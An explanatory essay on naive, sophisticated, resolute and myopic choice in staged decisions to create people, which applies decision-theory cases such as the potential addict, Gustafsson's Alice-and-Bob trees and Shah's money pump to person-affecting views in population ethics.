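# Naive, Sophisticated and Resolute Choice in Staged Decisions to Create People and Digital Minds

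## Planning over several steps, and views that put existing people first

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, how many people there will be and how well they will live. Person-affecting views give priority to people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, over people whose existence depends on the choice. On these views, other things equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to.

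Views that put existing people first run into difficulty when creation takes more than one step. A couple decides whether to have a child, and years later how much to spend on the child. A company decides whether to build an artificial mind, and afterwards how to treat it. While the being's existence is still optional, its interests count for little or nothing, but once it exists they count in full. The verdict on the later step can therefore change between planning it and taking it, even if everything goes as expected.

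Economists had studied this kind of reversal long before, in addicts and in people who plan to save but then spend. They and later philosophers worked out several strategies for an agent whose ranking of the options will change partway through a plan.

### The potential addict

A decision tree is a diagram of choices in the order they are made. Each node is a point of choice, the branches leaving it are the options there, and each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what to do at every node one might reach. Where chance plays no part, a plan picks out a single path and therefore a single outcome.

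The economist Peter Hammond published the classic example in 1976, and Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* lays it out in full. A man is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. If he abstains, the decision tree ends. If he tries it, he reaches a second node, where he can stop while the drug is still harmless or carry on and become an addict. At the start, he most prefers trying the drug and then stopping, followed by abstaining, with addiction last. At the second node he is hooked, and he prefers carrying on to stopping. He knows all this in advance.

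Decision theorists call his condition dynamic inconsistency, meaning that he ranks a later option one way in advance and the opposite way when he reaches it, with no new information. Someone who cancels a picnic because it has started to rain is not inconsistent, because the rain is new information. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives the example of a student who resolves to start studying tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, resolves the same thing again.

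What becomes of the potential addict depends on how he chooses.

A naive chooser starts on the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will keep to it. He tries the drug, meaning to stop, but at the second node he prefers to carry on, so he does. He ends up with addiction, the outcome he ranked last.

Under sophisticated choice, a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug predicts what he will do later and takes that prediction as fixed. He uses backward induction, solving the last decision node first and then working back to the start. He predicts that if he tries the drug, he will continue at the second node and become addicted. He therefore rules out trying it and then stopping, however attractive that plan looks. The remaining options are addiction and abstention, and he abstains.

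Under resolute choice, he adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it even when he later judges it better to depart from it. He tries the drug and stops, although by then he would rather keep taking it. By his ranking at the start, he does better than he would under naive or sophisticated choice.

In the 1950s, Robert Strotz studied consumers who abandon their own spending plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. He described "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Robert Pollak continued that work in the 1960s. Hammond extended the problem beyond consumption and gave consistent planning its present name, sophisticated choice. In his 1990 book, Edward McClennen set out the full theory of resolute choice and defended it as cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves.

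Resolve is easy to confuse with binding oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of Homer's Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home but knows that their song will make him want to stay. He has his crew tie him to the mast. This is sophisticated choice in a decision tree of the same shape as the potential addict's, with being tied to the mast in place of abstaining. Ulysses suffers some humiliation, but he removes the later choice and still hears the song on his way home. A resolute Ulysses would stay untied and sail past even though he was free to stop. The potential addict has no way to bind himself, so he can avoid the later choice only by never trying the drug. What someone who creates a person can achieve through foresight depends heavily on whether they can bind themselves, for example with a contract or a trust fund.

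Bradley and Stefánsson report in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists favor sophisticated choice. The usual objection to resolute choice, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is unclear what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If the agent cares about sticking to her plan, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she is then not choosing against her preferences. If she cannot depart from the plan, she has no real choice at the later node.

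Resolute choice also conflicts with separability, the requirement that a choice at a node depend only on what can still happen, not on the past or on paths no longer open. Suppose two men reach the addict's second node with the same craving and the same two options, but only one of them made a plan at the start. The resolute man stops and the man without a plan carries on, though they differ only in their pasts. A defender of resolute choice has to say that the past can matter in this way. Most people would agree that it can when someone has made a promise, but the case for a private plan is weaker.

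### Why myopic choice is something else

Many texts, including Lotito's and the encyclopedia entry that discusses Ulysses, treat "naive" and "myopic" as synonyms. In staged creation the two differ, so it is useful to keep them separate.

A naive agent looks at the whole tree but misjudges what he will want later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a paper on inferring what people want from what they do, defines a naive agent as one who models his future self as sharing his present values. A myopic agent has no model of his future self and compares only the results of the next step, as if no later choice would follow.

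But the next step may have no outcome of its own. If the potential addict tries the drug, he reaches another node in the decision tree, not an outcome. To compare trying with abstaining, he needs a default, which is an assumption about what happens after his step if nobody chooses anything further. If the default is that he stops after one dose, he tries the drug and ends up addicted, like the naive man. If the default is that habits continue, trying looks like addiction, so he abstains like the sophisticated man, but without his foresight. We therefore can't say what a myopic agent would do until we specify the default.

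*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond 2026) considers decision trees too large for anyone to analyse to the end. Any agent facing such a tree has to cut it somewhere and give each cut a number for the value of everything beyond it. Chess programs do this when they calculate some moves ahead and then score the position. A good score reflects the choices still to come, which a myopic default leaves out. Hammond describes the "entirely myopic agent" as lurching from one model of the situation to the next.

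### Whose welfare counts

A case from Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* shows the appeal of person-affecting views. A donor has $4,500. Giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child, who would live about 70 more years. Giving it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If humanity survives, the future will hold a hundred quadrillion good lives of about 70 years each. The second gift therefore yields ten lives in expectation, or 700 years of life, compared with 70 years for the first. Many people would still save the child. The natural explanation is that the child exists and will exist whatever the donor does, while nearly all of those future people might never exist.

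This reaction often rests on two claims. The first is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if the person never exists, there is nobody to be worse off. Together they imply that adding a happy person does not, by itself, make things better. Not every person-affecting view accepts both claims.

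The views differ over whose welfare has full weight.

*Presentism* is the view that only people who exist at the time of choice count. A presentist deciding where to bury toxic waste that will leak in two hundred years gives no weight to the people the leak will harm, because none of them exists yet.

*Necessitarianism* is the view that the only people who count in a choice are those who will exist whichever option is chosen. If a couple choosing a house will have a certain child whichever house they pick, a necessitarian takes that child's interests into account, but not when the couple are still deciding whether to have the child.

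*Actualism* is the view that only people who do or will in fact exist count. If the couple have the child, an actualist counts its welfare in judging their decision, but if they stay childless, there is no one whose missing happiness could count against them. This is awkward because who matters in the decision depends on what the couple decide.

Thornley lists two further families of views that compare outcomes. Comparativists discount people who exist in only one of the two outcomes. Harm-minimisers aim to minimise how far people fall short of the welfare they could have had. They also hold that nobody is harmed in an outcome where they do not exist. Many published views combine these ideas or leave the details open.

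Views within the same family can also differ in other ways, including how they treat miserable lives. If the welfare of optional people never matters, someone who makes a small sacrifice to prevent the creation of a vast number of miserable people acts wrongly. Hardly anyone believes this, so most defenders accept the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones.

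Views that put existing people first also differ on choices between possible people. Suppose an agent will create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, a different person, with a welfare of 1. Unhealthy's life would be good, though only barely, and Unhealthy could not have had Healthy's life instead. On a *narrow* view, the agent may create either of them. On a *wide* view, the agent must create Healthy. Wide views get this result by treating the two as if they were one person who will exist either way and whose welfare depends on the choice.

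Suppose that adding a happy person would reduce an existing person's welfare from 100 units to 99. Thornley calls a view *soft* if it permits adding the person when the new life is good enough, and *hard* if it forbids this however good the new life is. Neither kind of view requires adding the person.

### Optional at one node, counted at the next

Under presentism and necessitarianism, whether a person's interests count depends on when the choice is made, so the answer can change from one node of a decision tree to the next. Gustafsson describes a tree in which Alice exists on every path. Going up at the first node leads to an outcome with only Alice, while going down leads to a second node, from which every path contains both Alice and Bob. Bob's existence is optional at the first node, but by the second the agent can no longer prevent it, and a view that had set his interests aside must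 now count them.

A numerical example shows how closely this resembles the potential addict's case. Mara lives alone on a small island. An agency can create a second person, Ned, there and will later decide who gets the fertile land. Ned's labour would make Mara better off, provided she keeps that land.

| Path | Drug version | Island version | Mara | Ned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | try, then stop | create Ned, leave the land to Mara | 12 | 1 |
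| b | try, then carry on | create Ned, divide the land | 8 | 9 |
| c | abstain | do not create Ned | 10 | – |

Suppose the agency is necessitarian and adds up the welfare of everyone who counts. At the first node only Mara counts, so the agency ranks a above c and c above b. At the second node Ned exists on both remaining paths, so he counts too. The totals are now 13 for a and 17 for b, and the agency prefers b. Its preferences follow the same pattern as the addict's. A naive agency creates Ned for Mara's benefit and then divides the land, which leaves Mara worse off than if it had done nothing. A sophisticated agency foresees the division and never creates him. A resolute agency creates him but leaves the land with Mara, so his welfare is only 1. A myopic agency creates Ned if the land stays with Mara by default, but not if the law divides it automatically.

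A presentist agency acts the same way here, because Ned is alive by the second node. The two views differ if the first step only makes his future birth certain, for example through an irrevocable instruction to a clinic. A necessitarian counts Ned from then on, while a presentist ignores him until he exists.

Actualism is harder to assess. If the agency is in fact going to create Ned, then he is actual, and an actualist has to count him from the first node on, so his standing does not change along that path. But who counts can change along a path the agent does not take. Gustafsson stipulates that the agent will in fact go up and leave Alice alone, so only Alice's interests matter at the first node. Had the agent gone down, Alice and the second person would both have been actual, and both would have counted at the second node. An actualist who asks at the first node what ought to happen at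 the second can therefore get a different answer from the one she would get if she were at the second node.

The agency applies the same rule at both nodes, but to a different set of people at each. Similarly, Jaffray notes in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that people who depart from expected utility, the standard rule of weighting each outcome's value by its probability, can become dynamically inconsistent while keeping the same criterion throughout.

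The addict is a poor analogy in one respect, however, because his later preference comes from the drug, which gives good grounds for distrusting it. The same is true of a preference produced by the Sirens' songs. Nothing comparable discredits the agency's later evaluation, which differs from the earlier one because there is now a second person with something to lose. A resolute agency is therefore turning down a person, Ned, rather than resisting a craving as a resolute addict does.

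### Three ways to go wrong

Critics say of many sequences of choices that they are self-defeating. The charge covers failures of quite different weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the exchange. He owns a C and has $100. He pays a dollar for a B, another for an A, and a third to get his C back, which leaves him with the computer he started with and $97. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns the agent to the starting point with less money. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) criticise such agents because they "give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free". Alex never prefers having less money, so he cannot excuse the loss by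 saying that his preferences changed. That is why Gustafsson (2022) can use such pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

Alex does not foresee the later offers, and foresight would protect him from only some money pumps. *Money Pump with Foresight*, a paper on agents with circular preferences like his, shows that backward induction stops the standard pump. It also constructs another pump that works despite foresight if the exploiter is persistent, though a resolute chooser escapes both.

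A series of permissible choices can lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone who counts, even if no money changes hands. The philosopher John Broome's example is Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Assume that obeying God and saving Isaac are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Then it is permissible for Abraham to set out for the mountain, and also to turn back at its foot, since the two options are still incomparable. But making both choices is definitely worse for father and son than never setting out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between them. Person-affecting views can lead to the same problem, because many of them imply that creating a happy person and not creating one are incomparable.

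Sophisticated agents can still make choices that leave them worse off for certain. Jaffray works through a decision tree in which the agent dislikes bets with unknown odds. The agent reasons soundly at every node and correctly foresees that on one branch she would later abandon her best plan. She therefore takes the other branch, where she receives slightly less than that plan would have given her, whatever happens.

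In a population case, who counts varies from node to node, so "everyone who counts" in the condition should include anyone who counts at any node the agent passes through. Otherwise one could fault the naive agency on the island by leaving Ned out.

The naive agency ends up with an outcome that is worse only by its earlier evaluation. Dividing the land gives Mara 8 when she could have had 10, which is the worst available result by the ranking at the first node. By the ranking at the second node, it is better than the only remaining alternative. Ned, at 9, has no complaint. No resources have been wasted, and no other path is better for both of them. The other two paths are better for Mara, but one leaves Ned at 1 and in the other he never exists.

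This is a failure if the earlier evaluation has authority over the later one, as most people think it does for the addict. Either way, Mara can complain that the agency knew how it would judge once Ned was alive and went ahead anyway, leaving her worse off. She can make this complaint while agreeing that the land ought to be divided now that Ned is there.

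## A choice about Alice followed by a choice about Bob

The island story has the same structure as Case One in Gustafsson's (2024) *The Need for Merely Possible People*, a decision tree involving Alice and Bob. If the agent goes up at the first node, only Alice ever exists, with a welfare of 3. If the agent goes down, she reaches a second node, where going up gives Alice 2 and Bob 5, and going down gives Alice 4 and Bob 1. Below, (4, 1) means that Alice has a welfare of 4 and Bob has a welfare of 1.

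Gustafsson built the tree as an argument against actualism and does not discuss necessitarianism. But necessitarianism is simpler to try first, because the agent can tell who counts at a node without knowing what she will do there. Suppose she adds up the welfare of everyone who counts. At the first node only Alice exists on every path, so the agent ranks (4, 1) first, Alice alone at 3 second and (2, 5) last. At the second node Bob counts too, so she ranks (2, 5), which totals 7, above (4, 1), which totals 5.

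| Strategy | What the necessitarian agent does | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | goes down, aiming at (4, 1), then goes up | 2 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | foresees this and goes up at once | 3 | – |
| Resolute | goes down twice | 4 | 1 |

As on the island, the three strategies lead to three different outcomes, and the person who was there first does worst when the agent is naive and best when the agent is resolute. The naive outcome also has the highest total. The naive necessitarian reaches it by mistake, but a total utilitarian would aim for it from the start, because they count everyone at both nodes.

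The reversal doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Moving from (4, 1) to (2, 5) lowers Alice's welfare by 2 and raises Bob's by 4. It also raises the welfare of the worse-off person, so an agent who gives priority to the badly off would make the same choice. To prefer (4, 1) at the second node, an agent who weighs the two people's welfare would have to give Alice's more than twice the weight of Bob's, and the only reason to favour her by then is that she was going to exist anyway.

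The sophisticated agent chooses at only one node, where only Alice counts. Because the agent has foresight, Alice gets 3 rather than the 2 she gets from the naive agent, but going down twice would have given her 4. The outcome is therefore worse for everyone who counted when the agent chose than another outcome the agent could have reached.

### Counting only actual people

Gustafsson traces actualism to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wanted morality to respect the future interests of unborn people, but only those who will in fact be born. Quine had independent grounds for refusing to recognise merely possible things of any kind, including people.

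Gustafsson stipulates that the agent could go down at every node she reached but would go up, and that she knows this in advance. So only Alice counts at the first node, while both Alice and Bob would count at the second.

By backward induction, the agent ought to go up at the second node, because 7 is more than 5. At the first node she takes that later choice as given, compares 3 for Alice with 2 for Alice, and again ought to go up. The agent does everything that actualism requires, and Alice gets 3. If the agent had done the opposite at both nodes, Alice, the only actual person, would have had 4.

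In Case One, actualism violates a Pareto principle that Gustafsson calls Weak Sequential Status-Confined Pareto. Suppose one outcome is better than another for everyone whose interests matter, and some available sequence of choices leads to the better one. Under this principle, it cannot be that the agent ought to make every choice in a sequence that leads to the worse one. Actualism requires such a sequence in Case One, and the outcome is worse for the only person whose interests it counts.

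The argument needs few other assumptions. Critics of backward induction ask why we should expect an agent to choose rationally at a node she could reach only by choosing irrationally. But in Case One the recommended first step ends the tree, and Gustafsson points out that one can defend backward induction in such trees without assuming that she would choose rationally there.

The argument also works without utilitarianism. Gustafsson instead uses a principle called Weak Anonymous Status-Confined Pareto. Under this principle, if outcome X is better than outcome Y for everyone who matters, X is also better than any outcome that differs from Y only in who occupies which position. Swapping Alice and Bob in (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is worse for both of them than (2, 5). The principle therefore implies that (2, 5) is better than (4, 1).

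Actualism's verdict at the first node depends on what we stipulate the agent will do. If she were in fact going to create Bob and then go up, Bob would count from the first node on, going down would be worth 7 against 3, and actualism would require her to go down. So whichever way she goes at the first node, she does what she ought to do. An actualist can avoid the violation by creating Bob, but if she leaves Alice alone at 3, actualism gives nobody a ground for criticising her. A necessitarian cannot avoid it this way, because only Alice counts at the first node whatever the agent does next.

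Actualists might also point out that (4, 1) contains an extra person, Bob, who would count if that outcome came about and could complain of getting 1 instead of 5. Gustafsson answers that the agent will not go down, so Bob never exists and his interests don't matter. An actualist has to accept this answer, but it means the objection in Case One relies on ignoring someone who would have had a grievance.

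Case Two avoids that weakness. Going up at the first node leaves Alice alone at 2. At the second node, going up gives Alice 1 and Bob 7, while going down leaves Alice alone at 3. The agent would again go up at each node. If she reached the second node, she would create Bob, so both people would be actual and she ought to go up, because 8 is more than 3. At the first node only Alice is actual, and going up gives Alice 2 instead of the 1 she would get if the agent went down and then up. The agent therefore leaves Alice at 2, although going down twice would have left Alice at 3. An agent who averages welfare instead of adding it does the same, since she compares 4 with 3 at the second node and 2 with 1 at the first.

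Here the two outcomes contain the same people, and one is better for all of them. Actualism combined with total or average utilitarianism thus violates what Gustafsson calls Weak Sequential Fixed-Population Pareto, which is the earlier sequential principle applied to outcomes with the same population. Gustafsson considers this the more worrying failure, and that seems right, because nobody in the better outcome could object to it.

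Case Two is not a problem for necessitarianism. Bob's existence is still optional at the second node, so only Alice counts, and the agent goes down both times and gives her 3.

The actualist's failure depends on the stipulation even more in Case Two than in Case One. In Case One, Bob exists on both branches of the second node, so the agent ought to go up whatever she would in fact do. In Case Two, he exists only if she goes up. If she would go down, he would not be actual, and going down would be the right choice at both nodes. An agent could therefore reach any of the three outcomes, including one that leaves Alice at 2, while doing everything actualism requires.

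### Following the best plan instead

It is natural to suspect backward induction of causing the trouble. Gustafsson therefore runs the cases again with naive choice.

In Case One the agent will still in fact go up at the first node, so only Alice is actual. The best plan for Alice is to go down twice, so the agent ought to go down at the first node. At the second node both people would be actual, so the agent ought to go up. These choices lead to (2, 5). Going up at the first node would have been better for Alice (3 rather than 2), so the first Pareto principle fails again.

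This version of the objection is less convincing. Only Alice counts because the agent goes up at the first node, which the agent ought not to do. If the agent did as she ought, Bob would exist and would count from the start. The outcome (2, 5) would then no longer be worse for everyone who counts, and it would have the highest total of the three. So an obedient naive actualist does not violate the principle in Case One.

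In Case Two the required choices lead to Alice at 1 and Bob at 7. No other outcome in the tree contains the same two people, so the fixed-population principle does not rule this outcome out.

Gustafsson's Case Three is harder on the naive actualist. It has three nodes:

- At the first node, going up leaves Alice alone at 1, and going down leads to the second node.
- At the second node, going down gives Alice 2 and Bob −8, and going up leads to the third node.
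- At the third node, going up puts both of them at −2, and going down leaves Alice alone at −1.

The agent would go up at each node, so at the first node only Alice is actual. The best plan for Alice is to go down twice, which gives her 2, so the agent ought to go down. If the agent were at the second or third node, Bob would be actual too, because she would be heading for the outcome with both people at −2. The totals still reachable from the second node are −6, −4 and −1, so she ought to go up there and then down at the third node to reach −1. The required choices therefore lead to Alice alone at −1, though going up at the first node would have led to Alice alone at 1.

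As in Case One, the agent disobeys by going up at the first node. But in this case she would break a requirement whichever path she took through the tree.

| Path | Outcome | Who is actual | What the agent fails to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | Alice 1 | Alice | go down at the first node, towards Alice's 2 |
| down, up, up | Alice −2, Bob −2 | both | go down at the third node, to Alice alone at −1 |
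| down, up, down | Alice −1 | Alice | go down at the second node, to Alice's 2 |
| down, down | Alice 2, Bob −8 | both | go up at the second node, towards Alice alone at −1 |

If Bob will never exist, his −8 does not count, and the agent ought to aim for the outcome with Alice's 2. But if she is going to reach that outcome, Bob is actual, and she ought to avoid it by never creating him. If she does avoid it, his −8 no longer counts, and she ought to have aimed for that outcome after all. Each node, taken alone, offers a choice that complies, but no sequence of choices complies at every node.

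### A plan that is best only if nobody follows it

A resolute necessitarian can go down twice in Case One, because her ranking at the first node stays the same whatever she does later. An actualist has no fixed ranking to stick to, because her ranking at that node depends on which plan she will carry out.

| Plan the agent will follow | Who is actual | Value of Alice alone | Value of (4, 1) | Value of (2, 5) |
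|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave Alice alone | Alice | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | both | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| (2, 5) | both | 3 | 5 | 7 |

If the agent is going to leave Alice alone, (4, 1) is the best plan. If she adopts that plan and will carry it out, Bob becomes actual, and (2, 5) ranks higher even from the first node. Her starting evaluation has changed because she decided to act on it, not because she weakened at the second node as the addict does. Only (2, 5) remains the best plan if the agent follows it, so a consistently resolute actualist ends up where the naive necessitarian did.

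Spencer calls this defect elusive permissibility in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. An option is elusively permissible if it is permissible as long as the agent doesn't choose it, but would be wrong if the agent did. Spencer argues that no option can be like this, because whatever makes a choice permissible must still hold if the agent makes it. Beliefs work in a similar way. A man may have good evidence that he would make a good politician, but his coming to believe it would be strong evidence that he wouldn't. His current evidence therefore doesn't permit him to form the belief.

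The defect is most severe when an agent must choose which of two equally miserable people to create. Under actualism, whichever one she creates, she ought to have created the other. The philosopher Caspar Hare, whom Spencer quotes, describes such an agent as "weakly fated to do what you ought not to do".

Broome goes further and finds it implausible that what we ought to do could depend at all on what we do. Spencer thinks this dependence is harmless when an option is permissible if chosen and wrong if not chosen. Suppose someone can adopt either of two children and would do slightly more good for the second. If parents may favour their own child, adopting the first may be permissible only for someone who does adopt that child.

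Spencer's repair, *stable actualism*, permits only options that are best for actual people and would still be best for actual people if chosen, whenever such options exist. It rules out (4, 1) as a plan, but Gustafsson's problem remains when the agent works backwards through Case One. She predicts that going down would lead to (2, 5), so going up is best for actual people if she goes up, and it passes Spencer's test. She ought to go up, and Alice still gets 3 instead of 4.

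The alternative is to compare all three outcomes at once, as if the agent faced a single choice. Gustafsson notes that the sequential violation then disappears, and all that remains is that the right choice depends on the choice actually made. But the three outcomes fit a pattern that Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) use against actualism and related views in *The Parent Trap*. Their main example is Wilma, who has a genetic disease.

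- If Wilma stays childless, her welfare is 10.
- If she has a child without treatment, the child fulfils her emotional needs and she rises to 12, but the child has a miserable life at −1.
- If she first undergoes a costly cure, she falls to 2 and the child has a happy life at 10.

If Wilma stays childless, only she is actual, and she could have had 12. If she has the miserable child, the child is actual and she should have taken the cure. She can avoid wrongdoing only by taking the cure and having the child, which leaves her worse off by 8. Campbell and Kaczmarek show that the same holds for the other published views on which the moral status of an act depends on whether the agent performs it, including both completed forms of stable actualism. Case One, treated as a single choice, works the same way, since the agent can avoid wrongdoing only by creating Bob and leaving Alice with 2.

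Most people drawn to actualism want creating happy people to be optional. An actualist who compares whole plans must create Bob at Alice's expense. An actualist who works backwards may choose not to create Bob, because she has set aside (4, 1), the only outcome that made it look wrong to leave Alice alone. But working backwards also leads her to the Pareto violation.

Campbell and Kaczmarek try to apply this kind of foresight to the single choice. Wilma can see that the outcome with 12 is impermissible, and they think she shouldn't have to have a child if she can't have the outcome she prefers. For cases where no option passes Spencer's test, they construct a rule that permits an option if the option that defeats it is itself defeated. This rule allows Wilma to stay childless. But suppose her only alternative to childlessness is to create someone with a hellish life, which would benefit her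 slightly. If she creates the child, childlessness is better because of the child's misery. If she stays childless, creating the child would be better for Wilma, the only actual person. Each option defeats the other, so the rule also allows her to create the child, which Campbell and Kaczmarek rightly call absurd.

### Ways of resisting the argument

An actualist could deny that (4, 1) was ever available, because at the first node the agent can't control what she will do at the second, and she knows she would go up there. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, answers the same objection to a parallel argument. The agent would depart from the plan only because of the way she chooses, which is what we are assessing. We can't excuse a rule's bad results because people who follow the rule will never do better. This seems right as a criticism of actualism,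 but it is less fair as a criticism of the agent, who at the first node does the best she can for Alice given what she will do later.

Another way to avoid the conflict in Case One is to apply the restriction rigidly. If the agent will go up at the first node, Bob is not actual, and we could leave him out even when judging what she should do at the second node. She ought then to go down there, and the conflict disappears. Gustafsson raises two objections in a footnote. The first is that an agent at the second node could not apply the rule, because she would find Bob there, or certain to exist, and could not know that hers was not the actual world. Backward induction has to use the choice she would make in that position.

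For the second objection, suppose going down at the second node gives Alice 2 instead of 4, with Bob still at 1. The options are now (2, 5) and (2, 1). Alice fares the same either way and Bob doesn't count under the rigid rule, so the rule permits leaving him at 1 even though giving him 5 would make no one worse off.

The rigid rule also fails in a third way, for the same reason that (4, 1) fails as a plan. In the original Case One, it requires the agent to go down twice only if she does not. If she did, Bob would be actual, so he would count at the second node under the rigid rule as well, and she ought to have gone up.

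The necessitarian can still choose resolutely, going down twice and giving Alice 4. Gustafsson tests a resolute reply in the parallel argument, which concerns people who give priority to those with the worst prospects. Suppose an agent can give Alice and Bob 100 each, or give one of them 160 and the other 50. Before she chooses, a coin toss decides which of them would get the 160. Once the coin has landed, an agent who gives enough priority to the worse off chooses the equal split. But before the toss, Alice and Bob would each expect 105 if her policy were always to choose the unequal split, and only 100 given that she will choose the equal one.

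A resolute agent judges every plan from the start of the tree and keeps to the unequal one. Gustafsson objects that the start is only the point where someone began drawing the tree. In Case One, who counts also depends on where the tree starts. Suppose it starts earlier, when the agent could still have created nobody. A necessitarian at that node counts neither Alice nor Bob, so keeping to an evaluation made there gives her no reason to secure Alice's 4.

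The alternative of having each agent judge from the first choice she ever faced fails when different people choose at different nodes. If one official decides whether to create Bob and a successor divides the resources, the successor may never have faced a choice in which Bob's existence was optional. She then has no earlier plan to keep, so she gives Bob his 5. Judging everything from the beginning of time would put both officials under the same plan, but Gustafsson doubts that people who might never have existed had any expected welfare at that point. Necessitarians would have a bigger problem, because nobody's existence was certain then, so nobody would count.

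## Three trades that end where they began

Many people who have never heard of actualism or necessitarianism hold a looser view, that it is good to make people happy but neutral to make happy people. On this view, improving Alice's welfare is good if she will definitely exist, but if she may or may not exist and would have a good life, it doesn't matter whether she exists. Shah (2022), in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, presents a money pump against this intuition.

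An agent who thinks this way starts out in a world where Alice will never exist. Someone then offers him three trades.

| Trade | What happens to Alice | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | she will exist and be slightly happy | +$0.01 | +$0.01 |
| second | she will be very happy instead | −$1.00 | −$0.99 |
| third | she will not exist after all | +$0.01 | −$0.98 |

The agent accepts all three trades and ends up without Alice, as he began, but 98 cents poorer. The third trade prevents a life rather than ending one, as Shah explains to a reader who thought it involved killing.

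The two one-cent payments give the agent a reason to trade where he would otherwise be indifferent. They do this only if "neutral" means equally good. If creating Alice and not creating her are incomparable, adding a cent to one option need not make it better than the other, though such views are open to a different kind of money pump.

His ranking is circular, like Alex's in the computer example. Each trade is a choice between two futures, and Alice's welfare counts only if she exists in both, as she does in the second trade.

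Giving new lives a little weight doesn't prevent the loss. Shah considers a view that divides the value of a new life by ten. Suppose a very happy Alice is worth 2 units before the discount. The agent will create a slightly happy Alice for free, pay 1 unit to make her very happy, and then accept half a unit for her not to exist, because as a merely possible person she is worth only 0.2 units. After these trades, Alice doesn't exist and the agent has half a unit less than he started with.

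An exploiter could take more by setting each price close to the agent's limit. Let *v* be the undiscounted value of a very happy life for Alice, *s* that of a slightly happy one, and *k* the number by which the view divides the value of new lives. The agent would pay up to *s/k* for the first trade and up to *v* − *s* for the second, and would need at least *v/k* to accept the third. The exploiter can therefore extract almost (*v* − *s*)(1 − 1/*k*) per round. If *k* is 10, that is nine-tenths of the difference in value between the two lives. The amount falls to zero only if *k* is 1, which means new lives count in full.

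### One trade at a time

An obvious reply is that the agent should have foreseen the second trade and turned down the first. Shah answers by distinguishing local decision rules, which judge each trade without considering later ones, from global rules, which select a whole policy at once. The pump is an argument against local rules. A global rule that ignored every happy person who doesn't exist in all the available futures would avoid it, but Shah refers readers to Nick Beckstead's thesis for that rule's other problems.

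A local rule is myopic choice with the default that things stay as the last trade left them. Michael St. Jules, replying to Shah, doubts that anyone should want to choose this way. Someone who did would never go to work, since wages are useful only when spent later, and would see no point in buying food, since eating it is a separate act.

Shah answers that the trades only illustrate a fault in how the view ranks outcomes. This seems right but incomplete. A local rule gives almost anyone bad results, but it can't lead someone with a fixed, non-circular ranking back to the start with less money, because each trade would take him to something he ranks higher.

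Naive choice offers little protection either. A naive agent looks for the best plan, but there isn't one here, because each outcome is worse than some other. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a more lenient rule, which excludes an outcome only if some other outcome is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. In Shah's case this excludes only the final result, no Alice and 98 cents gone. The agent may therefore aim for a very happy Alice at a cost of 99 cents. After two trades, only two outcomes remain, and he prefers the one with no Alice and an extra cent.

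### The same trades with foresight

Now suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and that refusing any of them ends the series. He works backwards.

If he reached the third trade, Alice would be very happy and he would be 99 cents down. He would then accept a cent for her not to exist, since he is neutral about whether she does. Paying a dollar at the second trade would therefore leave him with no Alice and a loss of 98 cents. Refusing would leave him with a slightly happy Alice and a gain of one cent, so he refuses. At the first trade he compares that outcome with no Alice and no gain, and accepts.

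So, contrary to the obvious reply, foresight doesn't lead him to refuse the first trade. He would refuse it if the third offer didn't exist, because he would then foresee paying the dollar and keeping a very happy Alice, which he ranks below keeping his money and not creating her. Alice therefore exists only because of an offer that he never reaches. That offer is also why she stays only slightly happy, since he would pay a dollar to improve her life if he could trust himself not to sell her existence for a cent afterwards.

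*Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. Shah's trades do not meet this requirement as they stand.

### Offers that come back

In Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, a persistent exploiter repeats any refused offer in the next round, and there are exactly three rounds. Under these conditions, Shah's trades work even against an agent with foresight.

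Only the number of accepted trades matters now. With none, he has no Alice and no loss. One trade gives him a slightly happy Alice and a gain of one cent, two give him a very happy Alice and a loss of 99 cents, and three give him no Alice and a loss of 98 cents. He prefers each of these results to the one before it, so he will accept whatever he is offered in the last round. Knowing this, he sees that refusing in the second round would only leave him one trade behind at the end, so he accepts there too. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so he makes all three trades even though he foresees the result.

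Rabinowicz points out that the agent might know what to choose if he could see all the outcomes together, and calls a circular ranking of this sort benign. Such a ranking protects a resolute agent but not a sophisticated one, who only compares two outcomes at a time.

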